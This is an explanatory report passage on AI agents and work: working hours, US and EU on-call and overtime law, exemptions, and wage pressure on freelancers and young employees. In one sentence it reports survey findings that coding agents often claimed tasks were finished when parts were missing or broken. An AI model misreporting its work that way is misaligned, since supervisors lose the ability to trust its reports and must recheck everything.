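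A few months earlier, the same company had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) covered 120,620 people at 1,009 organizations. AI users had 17 more minutes of productive time a day than non-users, but the deepest users had a shorter average span than more moderate users, at 6 hours 46 minutes compared with 7 hours 5 minutes. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) reported that the average workday had shrunk by 2% as more people adopted AI. Even moderate users' spans in the mid-year data are more than an hour shorter than those of any group of AI users in the October data, so the results probably depend heavily on whom ActivTrak counts and how.

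ActivTrak has a commercial interest in the subject. The website that hosts its *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) advertises employee activity monitoring and tools that measure AI use, and employers worried about overwork or wasted AI spending are potential customers. The data also come only from employers who monitor their staff, and in the study by Jiang and colleagues, monitoring was associated with longer hours.

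### What changes with agents

Software developers are the best-studied users of AI agents. A developer can give an agent a task, start a second one while it runs, and come back to check the results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined how this affected working time at one company with a "2x mandate" for its use of AI. It compared developers with themselves before AI, so people who always worked long days could not distort the result.

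After developers adopted AI, the time between their first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes. Weekend work rose from 0.3 to 0.6 days a month. Both figures overstate the change in hours, because a developer who completes more tasks leaves more timestamps, and some of these will fall earlier or later in the day. The mandate may also have lengthened the day, since people under pressure to produce more might stay late even without an agent.

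Most of the extra output came from faster work. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers were active on 13% more days and submitted 59% more code changes per active day. Together, these increases amount to about 80% more code changes. The extra days account for around a fifth of that growth.

Developers mostly report that agents make their work easier. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% said agents reduced their workload and 72% said agents reduced their mental effort. Supervision was still demanding, as about two in five often found that an agent had reported a task as finished when parts were missing or broken, and 37% often had to restart sessions that had become too long or confused.

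*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) helps explain how people can save time with AI without working fewer hours. In two groups of coding-agent users that it compares, the median person reported saving nine hours in the past week. But when 44 people described work they had done only because they had an agent, 43 had used it to do something extra, and one said the work would have happened anyway, more slowly.

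AI can also save one person time while making a colleague work longer to check the result. Of 299 people who answered the question, 55% had handled a colleague's work that they suspected AI had written, losing an average of 1.6 hours a week to it. A survey that asks people only about their own tools would miss this.

### 72-hour weeks at AI companies

Some AI companies expect far longer hours than any of these studies found. A "996" schedule runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, which is 72 hours including meal breaks. It became notorious at Chinese technology companies in the 2010s, and China's Supreme People's Court declared it illegal in 2021. Since 2025, journalists have described AI startups in San Francisco that expect similar hours, and some of these startups say so in their job advertisements.

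An advertisement shows the hours a company asks for, which may differ from the hours people work. These companies also build AI, so their hours are weak evidence about the effect of using it. The schedule existed before ChatGPT. A startup that expects the first successful product to win most of the market has a reason to demand long hours whatever tools its staff use, and employees who own shares have a reason to agree.

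If AI tools were responsible for the 996 schedule, people who use them elsewhere should work similar hours. Humlum and Vestergaard's results for individual occupations, including software development, generally rule out changes above 6%, or 2.4 hours in a 40-hour week. A 996 schedule adds 32 hours. The reports therefore fit competition within one industry much better than a general effect of AI. That competition could still spread the schedule to companies that sell to AI firms or recruit the same people, but the diaries can't show whether it has, because Jiang and colleagues excluded the technology sector.

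Working-time law offers less protection against a 996 schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week) than the 72-hour week might suggest. In the US, the schedule is legal for adults, and many professionals would earn no overtime pay for it. In the EU, 12 hours off each night and a free Sunday would satisfy the rules on rest. The main obstacle there is the 48-hour limit on average weekly hours, which applies unless there is an opt-out.

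### Which findings are causal?

None of these studies gave AI to randomly chosen employees, but some provide stronger evidence of cause than others. The Danish study follows the same people over time and checks the result against employers' policies, so it is good evidence that chatbots had little effect on recorded hours through 2024. The monitoring result from the US diaries is also reasonably strong, because the self-employed serve as a comparison group. The ChatGPT result is weaker evidence, showing only that hours rose in the jobs that AI suited best, possibly in part because of AI.

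The nearest thing to an estimate for agents is the 40 minutes at one software company, and it is probably too high. An employer could get a better estimate by giving agents to randomly chosen teams first, then comparing their timesheets, login records and private time diaries with those of the other teams. If the diaries showed 44 hours of work while the timesheets still showed 40, the agents would have lengthened the working week without changing the payroll records.

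## Which hours must be paid when a person supervises AI agents?

If supervising agents lengthens an employee's working week but payroll records don't show the extra hours, a US employer may owe pay for them, and in the EU they may exceed the legal limit. Under both legal systems, whether time spent waiting on an agent counts as work depends partly on how free the employee is during it. US law uses this test to decide whether the time must be paid, and EU law to decide whether it counts toward the limit on working hours.

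Suppose an employee earns $20 an hour and works from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., five days a week, with an unpaid hour for lunch. At 6 p.m. the employee starts a group of agents that check the company's invoices overnight, then goes home. When an agent can't determine whether to approve a payment, it sends an alert to the employee's phone. At 7 a.m. the employee spends half an hour reviewing the night's output. The daytime shifts total 40 hours a week, so under US law the employer must pay $30 for each additional hour that counts as work.

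### The night under US law

The employer clearly owes pay for the morning review and for answering alerts. According to the Department of Labor's *FLSA Hours Worked Advisor*, all the time an on-call employee spends responding to calls counts as hours worked. The dispute is about the waiting in between, much of which the employee spends asleep.

Under the *On-call time* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, on-call employees are working if they must stay on the employer's premises, or so close that they can't use the time effectively for their own purposes, but not if they only have to leave word where the employer can reach them. An employee with a laptop fits neither description well. Kelley (2023) notes in *Wage Against the Machine* that remote staff can be on call anywhere with an internet connection, and that courts don't usually order pay just because someone has to return a message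 within a certain time.

The closest precedent is the Tenth Circuit's *Pabst v. Oklahoma Gas & Electric* (2000), a federal appeals court decision about technicians who monitored automated heat, fire and security alarms from home. Before a round of layoffs in 1994, 12 people had done this work on site in three shifts. The three technicians who sued were on call from 4:30 p.m. to 7:30 a.m. on weekdays and all weekend, and had to respond within 10 minutes, later extended to 15. They received three to five alarms a night, which took an average of 45 minutes each, and rarely got more than five hours of unbroken sleep. The company paid them only for the time they spent responding. The court held that it owed them for all 123 on-call hours a week, minus what it had already paid.

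Larry Barnes, who repaired medication-dispensing machines, claimed more than $2 million for being on duty around the clock. The Tenth Circuit rejected his claim in *Barnes v. Omnicell* (2024). He had an hour to respond, received no service tickets on at least half of his on-call days, and could otherwise spend the time as he wished. The decision is not binding precedent, but it fits the court's earlier cases, in which the frequency of calls was critical.

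If the agents send four alerts a night and the employee has 15 minutes to answer each one, the situation resembles *Pabst*. The employer would owe 13 hours for the night and half an hour for the review, or $405. If the employee has an hour to respond and gets an alert every second night, the situation resembles *Barnes*. On a night with one 20-minute alert, the employer would owe 50 minutes' pay, or $25. Approving a payment may take two minutes, compared with 45 in *Pabst*. A court could give that some weight, though an alert at 3 a.m. wakes the employee however long the task takes.

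The employer controls most of these facts. It can set the agents to save routine questions for the morning, or give the employee an hour to respond, and then it can leave the waiting time unpaid. If it needs answers within 15 minutes, hiring a second person for the night at $20 an hour would cost $260 in wages, while paying the first employee overtime for the same 13 hours would cost $390. The overtime premium therefore still encourages the employer to hire, as Congress intended, so long as the agents need a human at night.

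### Short tasks and short waits

An employer might argue that a quick approval is too trivial to pay for. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Where records show insubstantial or insignificant periods of time* lets employers leave time unpaid only for uncertain periods of a few seconds or minutes that they cannot practically record. The cases it cites include a 1955 decision that ten minutes a day is too much to ignore. Kelley expects the employer's argument to weaken as software times work more precisely. An agent's log shows when it sent an alert and when the employee answered, so five three-minute approvals are 15 minutes of timestamped work.

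Courts have considered whether employers must pay for small amounts of time spent at a computer. The law firm Crowe & Dunlevy describes a suit by more than 300 call-center employees whose employer, Nelnet, didn't pay them for the time they spent starting up their computers before clocking in. The trial court considered the amounts too small to matter, but the Tenth Circuit reversed its decision in 2021.

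Employers may also have to pay for gaps between tasks. The Department of Labor's *Hours Worked* treats rest breaks of 5 to about 20 minutes as working time. Waiting also counts when it is short, unpredictable and part of the job, according to federal rules reproduced by the Montana Department of Labor and Industry. An employee who watches an agent run for ten minutes and then gives it the next instruction is probably working the whole time.

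An employer can leave a meal break unpaid only if the employee is completely relieved of duty, generally for at least 30 minutes. Kelley warns that 20 minutes of work emails during lunch may turn the break into paid time. If the employee has overtime rights, the same reasoning would apply to sending prompts over lunch, as employees in the Berkeley study did.

### What the employer knows

The Texas Workforce Commission's *Suffered or Permitted to Work* explains that a US employer must pay for work it did not request, including work done at home, if it "knows or has reason to believe" that the employee is working. An employer that assigns overnight alerts obviously knows this. Oklahoma Gas & Electric claimed that it did not know about its technicians' other on-call work because they had reported only the time they spent on alarms. The Tenth Circuit said that this argument "borders on the disingenuous,"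 since the company had created the on-call system and told the technicians that it would pay only for time spent on alarms.

An employee who starts agents at 10 p.m. without being asked would have a harder time claiming pay for that work. In a 1986 decision that *Pabst* distinguished, the supermarket chain Food Lion avoided liability because it prohibited off-the-clock work and the employee could not prove that the company knew he was doing it.

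The Department of Labor (2020) advised in its guidance on remote work that employers with a reasonable system for reporting hours generally don't have to search device records for unreported work. That protects a company that never looks at its logs, even though its servers record every prompt. But a company whose managers review each employee's use of agents every week would have trouble claiming that it had no reason to know about the evening work.

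Logs can also miss work. Kelley describes a 2021 lawsuit in which a remote worker said her employer's tracking software did not count phone calls or time spent reading paper documents. The parties settled. Such software would also miss the time someone spends reading a printout of an agent's report at breakfast, but the employer is still responsible for keeping accurate records.

### The same night under EU law

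EU law has no category between working time and rest, so the 13 hours of waiting must be one or the other. The Court of Justice set out the current test in 2021, in a case about a technician at a Slovenian mountain transmitter who had to be able to return to work within an hour. The whole standby period counts as working time only if the employer's demands very significantly limit what the person can do with the time. The Court looks mainly at how quickly the person must respond, how often calls come and how long they take. It disregarded the remoteness of the site because the employer had not imposed it.

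When on-call workers must respond within a few minutes, the whole on-call period is normally working time. The Court ruled this way in 2018 for a Belgian volunteer firefighter who had to stay at home and be able to reach the station within eight minutes. But a Dublin firefighter who had at most ten minutes to respond had a weak claim in 2021, because he could drive a taxi while on call and did not have to answer every callout. By these standards, a night with four alerts and 15 minutes to answer each would probably be working time, though the worker's ability to respond from anywhere on a laptop helps the employer's case. A night with few alerts and an hour to answer each would be rest.

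If the demanding night counts as working time, the employee works 21.5 hours that day and cannot get the required 11 hours of daily rest. Even one such night a week would raise the average working week to 53.5 hours, above the 48-hour limit.

The quiet night can also break the rest rules. The 13 hours from 6 p.m. to 7 a.m. are only two more than the 11-hour minimum, so an alert that the employee answers between 8 p.m. and 5 a.m. leaves less than 11 unbroken hours both before and after it. After a 20-minute alert at 3 a.m., a full rest period would last until 2:20 p.m., and the employee would miss the morning review and most of the next shift. It is less clear whether tapping "approve" for 30 seconds interrupts rest. National laws and collective agreements can also make exceptions, such as for services that must run continuously, but the employee must normally receive equivalent rest. The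 Court held in 2003 that this rest should immediately follow the work it makes up for.

The Directive leaves pay to national law, so these rulings don't determine it. The Court has accepted that an employer may pay less for waiting than for active work, even when both are working time.

| Night | US law, for an employee with overtime rights | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts, one hour to respond | $15 for the morning review | Lawful: 13 hours of rest |
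| One 20-minute alert at 3 a.m., one hour to respond | $25 | Daily rest broken, unless an exception applies |
| Four alerts, 15 minutes to respond to each | $405, and lawful | Probably all working time, and unlawful as a regular schedule |

The one alert at 3 a.m. costs an American employer $10, but it may prevent a European employer from having the employee work again until that afternoon.

The two systems also treat unreported work differently. In 2019, in a case that a Spanish union brought against Deutsche Bank, the Court of Justice ruled that member states must require employers to set up an objective, reliable and accessible system for measuring each worker's daily hours. The bank had recorded only whole-day absences. An EU employer without such a system can't excuse missed rest by saying nobody reported the 3 a.m. alert. Agent logs could make the records more accurate, but *Working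 anytime, anywhere* (Blanco Ameneiros, 2026), a study for the EU agency Eurofound, warns that intrusive digital monitoring can increase stress and reduce workers' autonomy.

### Who has overtime rights?

Many American office workers would receive nothing extra for any of these nights, because the FLSA exempts executive, administrative and professional employees from overtime. The Department of Labor's *Defining and Delimiting the Exemptions* (2026) describes three tests that an employer must generally meet. The employee's salary must not vary with the quality or quantity of work, it must be at least $684 a week, and the employee's main duties must be executive, administrative or professional. The duties test is less demanding for employees who earn at least $107,432 a year.

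A 2024 rule would have raised the salary threshold to $1,128 a week, but federal courts struck it down, and in May 2026 the Department of Labor restored the old text, which sets the threshold at $684. That is $17.10 an hour over a 40-hour week, so few people who supervise software fail the salary test, and most cases depend on the duties test.

To be exempt, administrative employees must exercise "discretion and independent judgment" on significant matters. Professionals must mainly do intellectual work that requires advanced knowledge and consistent judgment, or creative work that requires originality or talent. Kelley argues that AI can take over the judgment that these exemptions depend on. If an agent decides which transactions look fraudulent and an accountant follows a fixed procedure to confirm each one, the accountant no longer does exempt work, even with the same title and salary.

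Zack Domb, a lawyer who represents workers, told Bloomberg Law's *AI Boosts Chances White-Collar Jobs Are Eligible for Overtime* (2025) that he expects more lawsuits on this theory. In 2015, a federal appeals court revived an early case brought by David Lola, a contract attorney who reviewed documents for the law firm Skadden. Lola said that he exercised no legal judgment and did work a machine could have done. The court reasoned that someone who does only tasks that a machine could perform entirely is not practicing law. The parties later settled. In a similar case against the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a judge denied overtime because the reviewer had used legal judgment.

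Courts are more likely to ask what judgment an employee exercises than to apply the reasoning in Lola's case literally. AI can now draft much of what lawyers write, so under a literal reading a lawyer could gain overtime rights because a new model came out, even if the lawyer's own work hadn't changed.

Employers can argue that directing agents is itself exempt work, because someone has to decide what an agent should do, which risks to accept and when to reject its answer. Nisha Verma, a lawyer at Dorsey & Whitney, told Bloomberg Law that an architect's use of AI can itself be an exercise of professional opinion. Federal law also bases the exemption on the employee's main value to the employer and requires no set share of time on exempt tasks, while California requires employees to spend more than half their time on such tasks.

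The argument that supervising AI agents requires independent judgment is strong for an employee who designs the process and weak for one who only approves the results. If the log shows 500 approvals in an eight-hour day, less than a minute each, and no rejections, it will be hard to argue that the job requires such judgment. The administrative exemption also requires work related to running the business, and supervising agents that answer customers' tickets looks more like producing the company's service.

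To qualify for the executive exemption, a manager must also regularly direct at least two other employees, and an AI agent isn't an employee. A manager whose team of five is replaced by 20 agents could therefore lose that exemption and gain overtime rights, unless another exemption applies.

Some employees would rather stay exempt from overtime pay. Erica Given, who advises employers at Fisher & Phillips, said that most see themselves as professionals and would resent becoming hourly staff because software does part of their job. A federal tax deduction for overtime pay, available through 2028, gives others a reason to challenge their exempt status.

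The EU's exception for managing executives and others who set their own hours is much narrower, because a high salary or professional judgment is not enough to qualify. For example, an accountant who has to answer alerts at night does not control those hours.

### $525 or $140

Suppose an employee earns a salary of $1,400 a week, works 50 hours, and proves in court that no exemption applied. The amount owed depends on which hours the salary was meant to cover.

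If the $1,400 covered 40 hours, the regular rate is $1,400 ÷ 40, or $35 an hour. The employee has received nothing for the last ten hours, so the employer owes time and a half for them, which is 10 × $52.50, or $525 a week.

If the $1,400 covered all 50 hours, the regular rate is $1,400 ÷ 50, or $28. The employee has already received $28 for every hour, so the employer owes only the extra half for the 10 overtime hours, which is 10 × $14, or $140.

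Federal regulations let an employer adopt the cheaper method in advance for someone whose weekly hours vary. The salary must stay the same in short weeks, and hourly pay must never fall below the minimum wage. Both sides must clearly understand that the salary covers all hours, and the employer must pay the half-rate premium on top. An employer that wrongly treated someone as exempt did not follow this rule, because it paid no premium.

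Several appeals courts have nevertheless used the half rate to calculate back pay where the salary was meant to cover all hours. They rely partly on Missel's case, in which the Supreme Court divided the rate clerk's flat weekly wage by all the hours he worked. Some trial courts have refused to do this. California's overtime law divides a full-time employee's salary by 40, which leads to the $525. Elsewhere, a sentence about hours in an offer letter could change the back pay owed by $385 a week.

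Over 100 such weeks, roughly the two years that employees can normally claim, the total is $52,500 by the first method and $14,000 by the half-rate method. The FLSA doubles the amount unless the employer acted reasonably and in good faith. The half-rate method also does less to discourage long hours. Going from 50 hours to 60 would add $525 a week under the first method but only about $93 under the half-rate method, because each extra hour lowers the regular rate.

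No court or labor agency in the US or EU appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on pay or working time for someone who supervises AI agents. In August 2025 Bloomberg Law reported a "dearth" of FLSA cases involving AI of any kind. The on-call cases are a fairly good guide to the overnight shift, since an agent's alert interrupts sleep just as a fire alarm does. The exemption question is much more open, and settlements like Lola's could keep it open for years.

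### The right to ignore an alert

A right to disconnect protects employees who don't answer work messages outside their hours, which overtime pay does not do. Blanco Ameneiros counts 13 EU countries with national provisions on this right in 2025, most of them introduced since the pandemic.

France's rules took effect in 2017 and require larger companies to negotiate over the use of digital tools outside working hours. Eight years later, French employees were among the least likely in the EU to be contacted after work. Blanco Ameneiros concludes from a review of research that such laws "seem to have a positive effect." The French ranking is encouraging but weak evidence on its own, since it doesn't show how much contact there would have been without the law. The case for reducing contact is stronger, because frequent messages outside working hours were among the features of working time in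 the study that most worsened stress and work-life balance.

How well these laws would work when the contact comes from an agent depends on their wording. An alert from the employer's software should count as contact from the employer, and a law that mentions only managers and colleagues would leave room for argument. An agreed on-call shift would usually still be lawful, so the employee in the overnight example might gain little. The right would help a colleague who is not on call but receives the agent's alerts anyway. It would do less for people who keep checking their agents because they want to, or because everyone else does.

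In 2021, the European Parliament called for an EU-wide right to disconnect from work. The European Commission has since consulted employers and unions on this right and on telework, and plans to use the results in a Quality Jobs Act. The Commission scheduled the proposal for the end of 2026. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether the act would be one directive or several laws, or whether it would include new measures in every area covered by the consultation. The European Trade Union Confederation wants binding legislation.

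*Parliament Has Spoken* (Williams Jimenez, 2026) reports that Parliament has since voted 413 to 210 for binding rules on stress and mental health at work, which gave the Commission three months to respond. The rules would require employers to assess workload and working time, involve workers' representatives and act on what they found. *Burnout* (Erne, 2026) reports that Parliament also wants a stronger right to switch off and a risk assessment before any major reorganization of work. Such a reorganization could include handing a night shift to agents. BusinessEurope and other employer federations wanted every reference to new EU legislation removed.

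Even if the Commission proposed a right to disconnect soon, employees would wait years for it. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's first draft to the deadline for national laws. At that pace, a right proposed in December 2026 would have to be in national law by the end of 2031.

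## Does competition from AI agents push pay toward or below the legal minimum?

AI agents can push pay down even if wage and overtime laws stay the same. An employer has little reason to pay a person more for a task than an agent would cost to do it equally well. If the agent costs less than a person earning the legal minimum, the employer would cut the job rather than pay that minimum.

### The most an employer will pay

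Suppose an agent can write a set of product descriptions for $12, and a person needs three hours to do it equally well. The employer will pay the person at most $12, which is $4 an hour. If the agent costs *c* and the person needs *h* hours, the limit is

highest hourly pay = *c* ÷ *h*

Three hours of an employee's time cost at least $21.75 at the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, so the employer saves at least $9.75 by using the agent for $12. No worker is paid $4 an hour, so an inspector would find no violation. Employees are still entitled to $7.25 an hour, but fewer people have jobs covered by the minimum wage. Stricter enforcement would not prevent this loss of coverage.

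A fast worker can still compete. On a $12 task, someone who finishes the descriptions in 1 hour and 39 minutes earns the federal minimum, and someone who finishes in 48 minutes earns $15 an hour. AI tools may make that speed possible. But if the agent's price halves to $6, the worker must finish in 50 minutes to earn even the federal minimum.

The limit caps pay for one task, but people may never work for that little. A person who can earn $15 an hour stocking shelves will turn down writing work at $4 an hour, and the agent will do it instead. Pay falls more widely only if so many people lose work to agents that they compete for the shelf-stocking jobs too.

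### What raises the ceiling

The $4 figure assumes that the agent's work is as good as the person's, nobody has to check it, and the employer can buy as much as it wants at $12. If any of these assumptions is false, the ceiling changes a lot.

| Situation | Most the employer would pay a person | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The agent costs $12 and always succeeds | $12 for three hours | $4.00 |
| Someone must also check its work, for $10 | $22 for three hours | $7.33 |
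| Its work needs checking and fails half the time | $44 for three hours | $14.67 |
| Computing power is scarce and the agent costs $60 | $60 for three hours | $20.00 |
| The agent can do only part of a $60 job, for $8 | $52 for one hour | $52.00 |

In the second row, an employee paid $20 an hour spends 30 minutes checking the descriptions. The cost of that checking alone raises the ceiling to eight cents above the federal minimum wage.

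If the agent also fails half the time, an employer that tries it first spends $22 and then still has to hire a person in half the cases. Hiring the person from the start is cheaper at any price up to $44. With a checking cost of *k* and a success rate of *p*, the formula becomes

highest hourly pay = (*c* + *k*) ÷ (*p* × *h*)

Better agents fail less often and need less checking, so these costs may protect pay only for a while.

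When computing power is scarce, a supplier has no reason to sell the agent's computing time for $12 if another customer would pay $60 for it. The effect on wages depends on the price employers pay for the agent, which can stay well above the cost of running the software while demand exceeds supply.

In the last row, the agent and the person complement each other. The agent does two hours' worth of the job for $8, and only a person can do the remaining hour. The finished job is worth $60 to the client, so the client would pay up to $52 for that hour. The person will probably get much less if many others can do the same work. If competition keeps the rate at $15 an hour, the cost of the job falls from $45 to $23, and the human part falls from three hours to one. Unless clients order three times as many jobs, people get fewer hours of work at the same hourly pay.

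### What economic models predict

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens when the same limit applies to every job. The model assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means knowing how to do all valuable work with enough computing power. It also assumes that computing power keeps growing. In the long run, the most that anyone can earn is

highest wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to replicate the person's work

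This is the same *c* ÷ *h* ceiling with the agent's cost spelled out, and it also applies to work that nobody automates. Restrepo expects people to keep some of the work that growth does not depend on, perhaps in hospitality or the arts. They keep it only because they charge less than the computing power to do it would cost.

In the model, wages as a whole do not fall below their level before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to an area without AGI and produced exactly what people had produced before, they would earn their old wages. If those wages were higher than what they earn in the AGI economy, the move would increase total output, and a competitive market would already have organized production that way. The group must therefore earn at least as much with AGI as without it.

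Labor's share of income nevertheless goes to zero. Suppose an economy produces $100 and pays $60 of it in wages, and later produces $1,000 and pays $66. Workers can buy 10% more than before, but their share has fallen from 60% to 6.6% because nearly all the growth went to the owners of computers.

An unchanged minimum wage would protect about as many people as before. But if legislators raised it tenfold along with output so that low-paid workers could share in the growth, employers would replace those workers, because replicating an hour of their work would cost only slightly more than it used to.

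Restrepo's reassurance about total wages applies only to the sum of all wages, so some people can lose heavily while others gain. The model has no minimum wage, and everyone in it finds work at some rate of pay. It also treats computing power and human skill as the only scarce resources. If data centers outbid the group in the AGI-free area for land and electricity, the group could not reproduce the old economy at the old cost. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AGI to increase the supply of such resources too.

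How wages change on the way to that long run depends on what limits automation. If computing power is the bottleneck, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough takes effect at once. People whose skills computers cannot yet replicate may earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when the last of their tasks becomes automatable. A guarantee about total wages would do little for an individual worker, such as a translator, who loses that premium.

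*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is less reassuring. In its model, work consists of tasks of different complexity, and technology automates ever more complex ones. Automation pushes wages down by leaving more people to compete for the remaining tasks, while capital accumulation pushes wages up by making those people more productive. If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. But if there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do and automation reaches it, wages collapse. They can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

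Part of this disagreement may come from different starting points. Restrepo compares wages with their level before AGI, whereas a collapse at the moment of full automation could start from a much higher level reached along the way. Restrepo's model also allows sudden falls in total wages when the pace of automation depends on breakthroughs. The disagreement about scarce resources is more basic, since Korinek and Suh find that resources in fixed supply may make the fall in wages worse.

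The models also differ on robots. Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines well enough to do physical work too. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes that assumption by making physical tasks more expensive to automate than mental ones. Labor then keeps a positive share of income even if computing power grows without limit, because the economy still needs people for some physical tasks. In a simpler model in *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), wages fall if AI replaces human labor, but workers can share the gains if AI complements it.

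These models show that the facts to watch are how much computing power costs, how much work still needs a person, and whether people who lose one kind of work can find another. The models cannot predict what someone will earn in 2030.

### Why freelancers' pay should fall first

If agents are already pulling pay down, the effect should appear first among the self-employed. A client can offer a freelancer $12 for a three-hour job, or $4 an hour, and if the freelancer accepts, the rate appears in the data as low pay. An employer in the US generally cannot offer an employee that rate, so the employee's job disappears instead.

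Freelancers also negotiate pay more often than employees. An employee's salary may stay the same for a year or more, and employers tend to avoid cutting it. A freelancer sets a price for each new job, so a cheaper AI model can affect the next quote. The client can switch to AI without dismissing anyone.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) describes how competition from AI can push pay down, drawing on interviews conducted between May and August 2025 with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who sold design, writing, software and marketing work online. A participant who does search engine optimization said that clients sometimes offer less than she asks and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." A client could lower the offer by making this claim, without using AI or even being right about what it could do.

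Another participant described an unwritten rule among freelancers that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. People now do it for $1 to $3. He first blamed inexperienced freelancers who undercut one another, and then design templates and AI. The rule worked like a wage floor, but the freelancers had no way to enforce it.

Hourly pay can rise even when the price per logo falls. Suppose a designer used to spend an hour on a $5 logo and now uses AI to make one in 15 minutes for $2. Hourly pay has risen from $5 to $8. But the designer now needs four orders to fill an hour, and if orders don't increase, weekly income falls.

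Of the 30 participants, 21 used generative AI in their own work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 said both. Hasan calls this an "adoption bind": freelancers use AI to keep up, but the same tools let clients and competitors push prices down. Only three participants described price pressure directly, and most of the 30 were students, so the interviews show how AI can lower pay but not how often it does.

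### What has happened to freelance work and earnings

Larger studies also show that freelancers in the most exposed fields have lost work. According to Chiu and colleagues' summary of the research, Demirci and colleagues found that job posts for automatable writing and coding fell by 21% compared with posts for more manual work, and posts for image creation fell by 17%. Teutloff and colleagues found the steepest declines in short jobs. In fields where AI complements people, such as machine learning, skilled freelancers got more work but novices got less.

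Fewer job posts could mean fewer jobs at the same rate, so earnings are better evidence of changes in pay. Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, before and after new AI tools came out in 2022. According to their Brookings summary, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, freelancers in more exposed occupations received 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less. Earnings per contract therefore fell by about 3%. Clients may have paid less for the same work or bought smaller jobs, but the figures can't show which without data on hours.

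Freelancers with the best records lost the most, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a summary of the same study. Freelancers who charge more because they write better lose that advantage when AI improves the writing of cheaper competitors.

Siddiq and Zhang's *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026) found signs of this in more recent data. The paper covers 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After the release of ChatGPT, the number of contracts for translation, the kind of work most exposed to AI, fell by about 7% compared with work that AI can hardly affect. In the last four quarters of the data, the gap was 9.6%.

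They also tested how clients chose freelancers, using a statistical model that predicted each freelancer's number of contracts from their profile, credentials, reputation and hourly rate. In the most exposed work, the combined importance of the first three, which measure skill and experience, fell by 7.8%, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. Some of the fall is automatic, because there were fewer contracts and the four factors' contributions have to add up to that smaller total. The rise for price is stronger evidence that clients' choices changed, since it went against the overall decline. Work also shifted toward cheaper freelancers.

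A shift like this can lower average pay even if nobody cuts their rate. If a $40-an-hour translator and a $20-an-hour translator each work ten hours, they earn an average of $30 an hour. If clients move five hours of work from the first to the second, the average falls to $25. But Siddiq and Zhang saw posted rates only once, in March 2026, so they can't show whether individual freelancers now charge less. Their sample also leaves out people who had closed their accounts by then, which could make the loss of work look smaller than it was.

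*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, though it comes from OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in good news about AI and freelancing. It finds that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Video and animation, which people rarely do in ChatGPT, grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fit this pattern, in which the kinds most common in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and the others gained it.

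Clients who want AI skills or AI-assisted work offer fixed budgets about 52% larger than those for other projects in the same field. This is good for freelancers who can get those projects, but the projects combine slightly more tasks on average, so part of the larger budget may pay for more hours. For example, a $1,520 project that takes 76 hours would pay $20 an hour, the same as a $1,000 project that takes 50 hours.

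There is fairly strong evidence that AI has reduced freelance work and earnings in some fields, but the evidence on hourly pay is thin. None of these studies shows how many freelancers earn less than the minimum wage that would apply to an employee.

### What has happened to employees

Among employees, hiring has changed much more than pay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated their payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, with data through June 2026. It covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees each month, at companies that use the payroll provider ADP. Total employment at these companies has grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. They found no sign of economy-wide job losses.

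The exception is workers aged 22 to 25. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, their employment fell by about 11%, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there are now 89, when there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace. That is a shortfall of 19%. A year earlier it was 15% by the same measure. (The 13% in earlier reports of the study came from a different method, which adjusted for changes at each company.)

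This gap arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed those they had. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced employees, in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their work.

Base pay followed similar trends in jobs more and less exposed to AI. But average pay can hold steady even when pay for similar workers falls, because a company that stops hiring juniors is left with better-paid staff. So Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at new hires and at people who stayed with the same employer. Starting pay for young new hires was not clearly related to AI exposure. Pay for people who stayed grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment.

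The minimum wage can't be the main reason that pay held up while the number of jobs fell, even though the *c* ÷ *h* calculation gives that result when a wage floor applies. Many of the exposed jobs, such as software development, pay far more than the legal minimum. Employers may be slow to change salaries, or AI may be taking over the easier parts of a job and leaving more valuable work to fewer people. If slow adjustment is the reason, pay could still fall later.

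The payroll data measure base pay, which excludes overtime and bonuses, so an employee who lost ten hours of overtime a week would appear to earn the same. The main results also cover only full-time staff and count people, not hours. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose Danish records include hours, found no effect of chatbots on hours or earnings through 2024.

It is also unclear how much of the 19% is due to AI. Exposed occupations employ more college graduates, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from about 18 percentage points to 9. That may overcorrect, since AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. The trends in the two groups of occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. For 2022 to 2024, a national survey shows a gap of about 2 points, compared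 with about 13 in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warning signs, not as an estimate of AI's effect.

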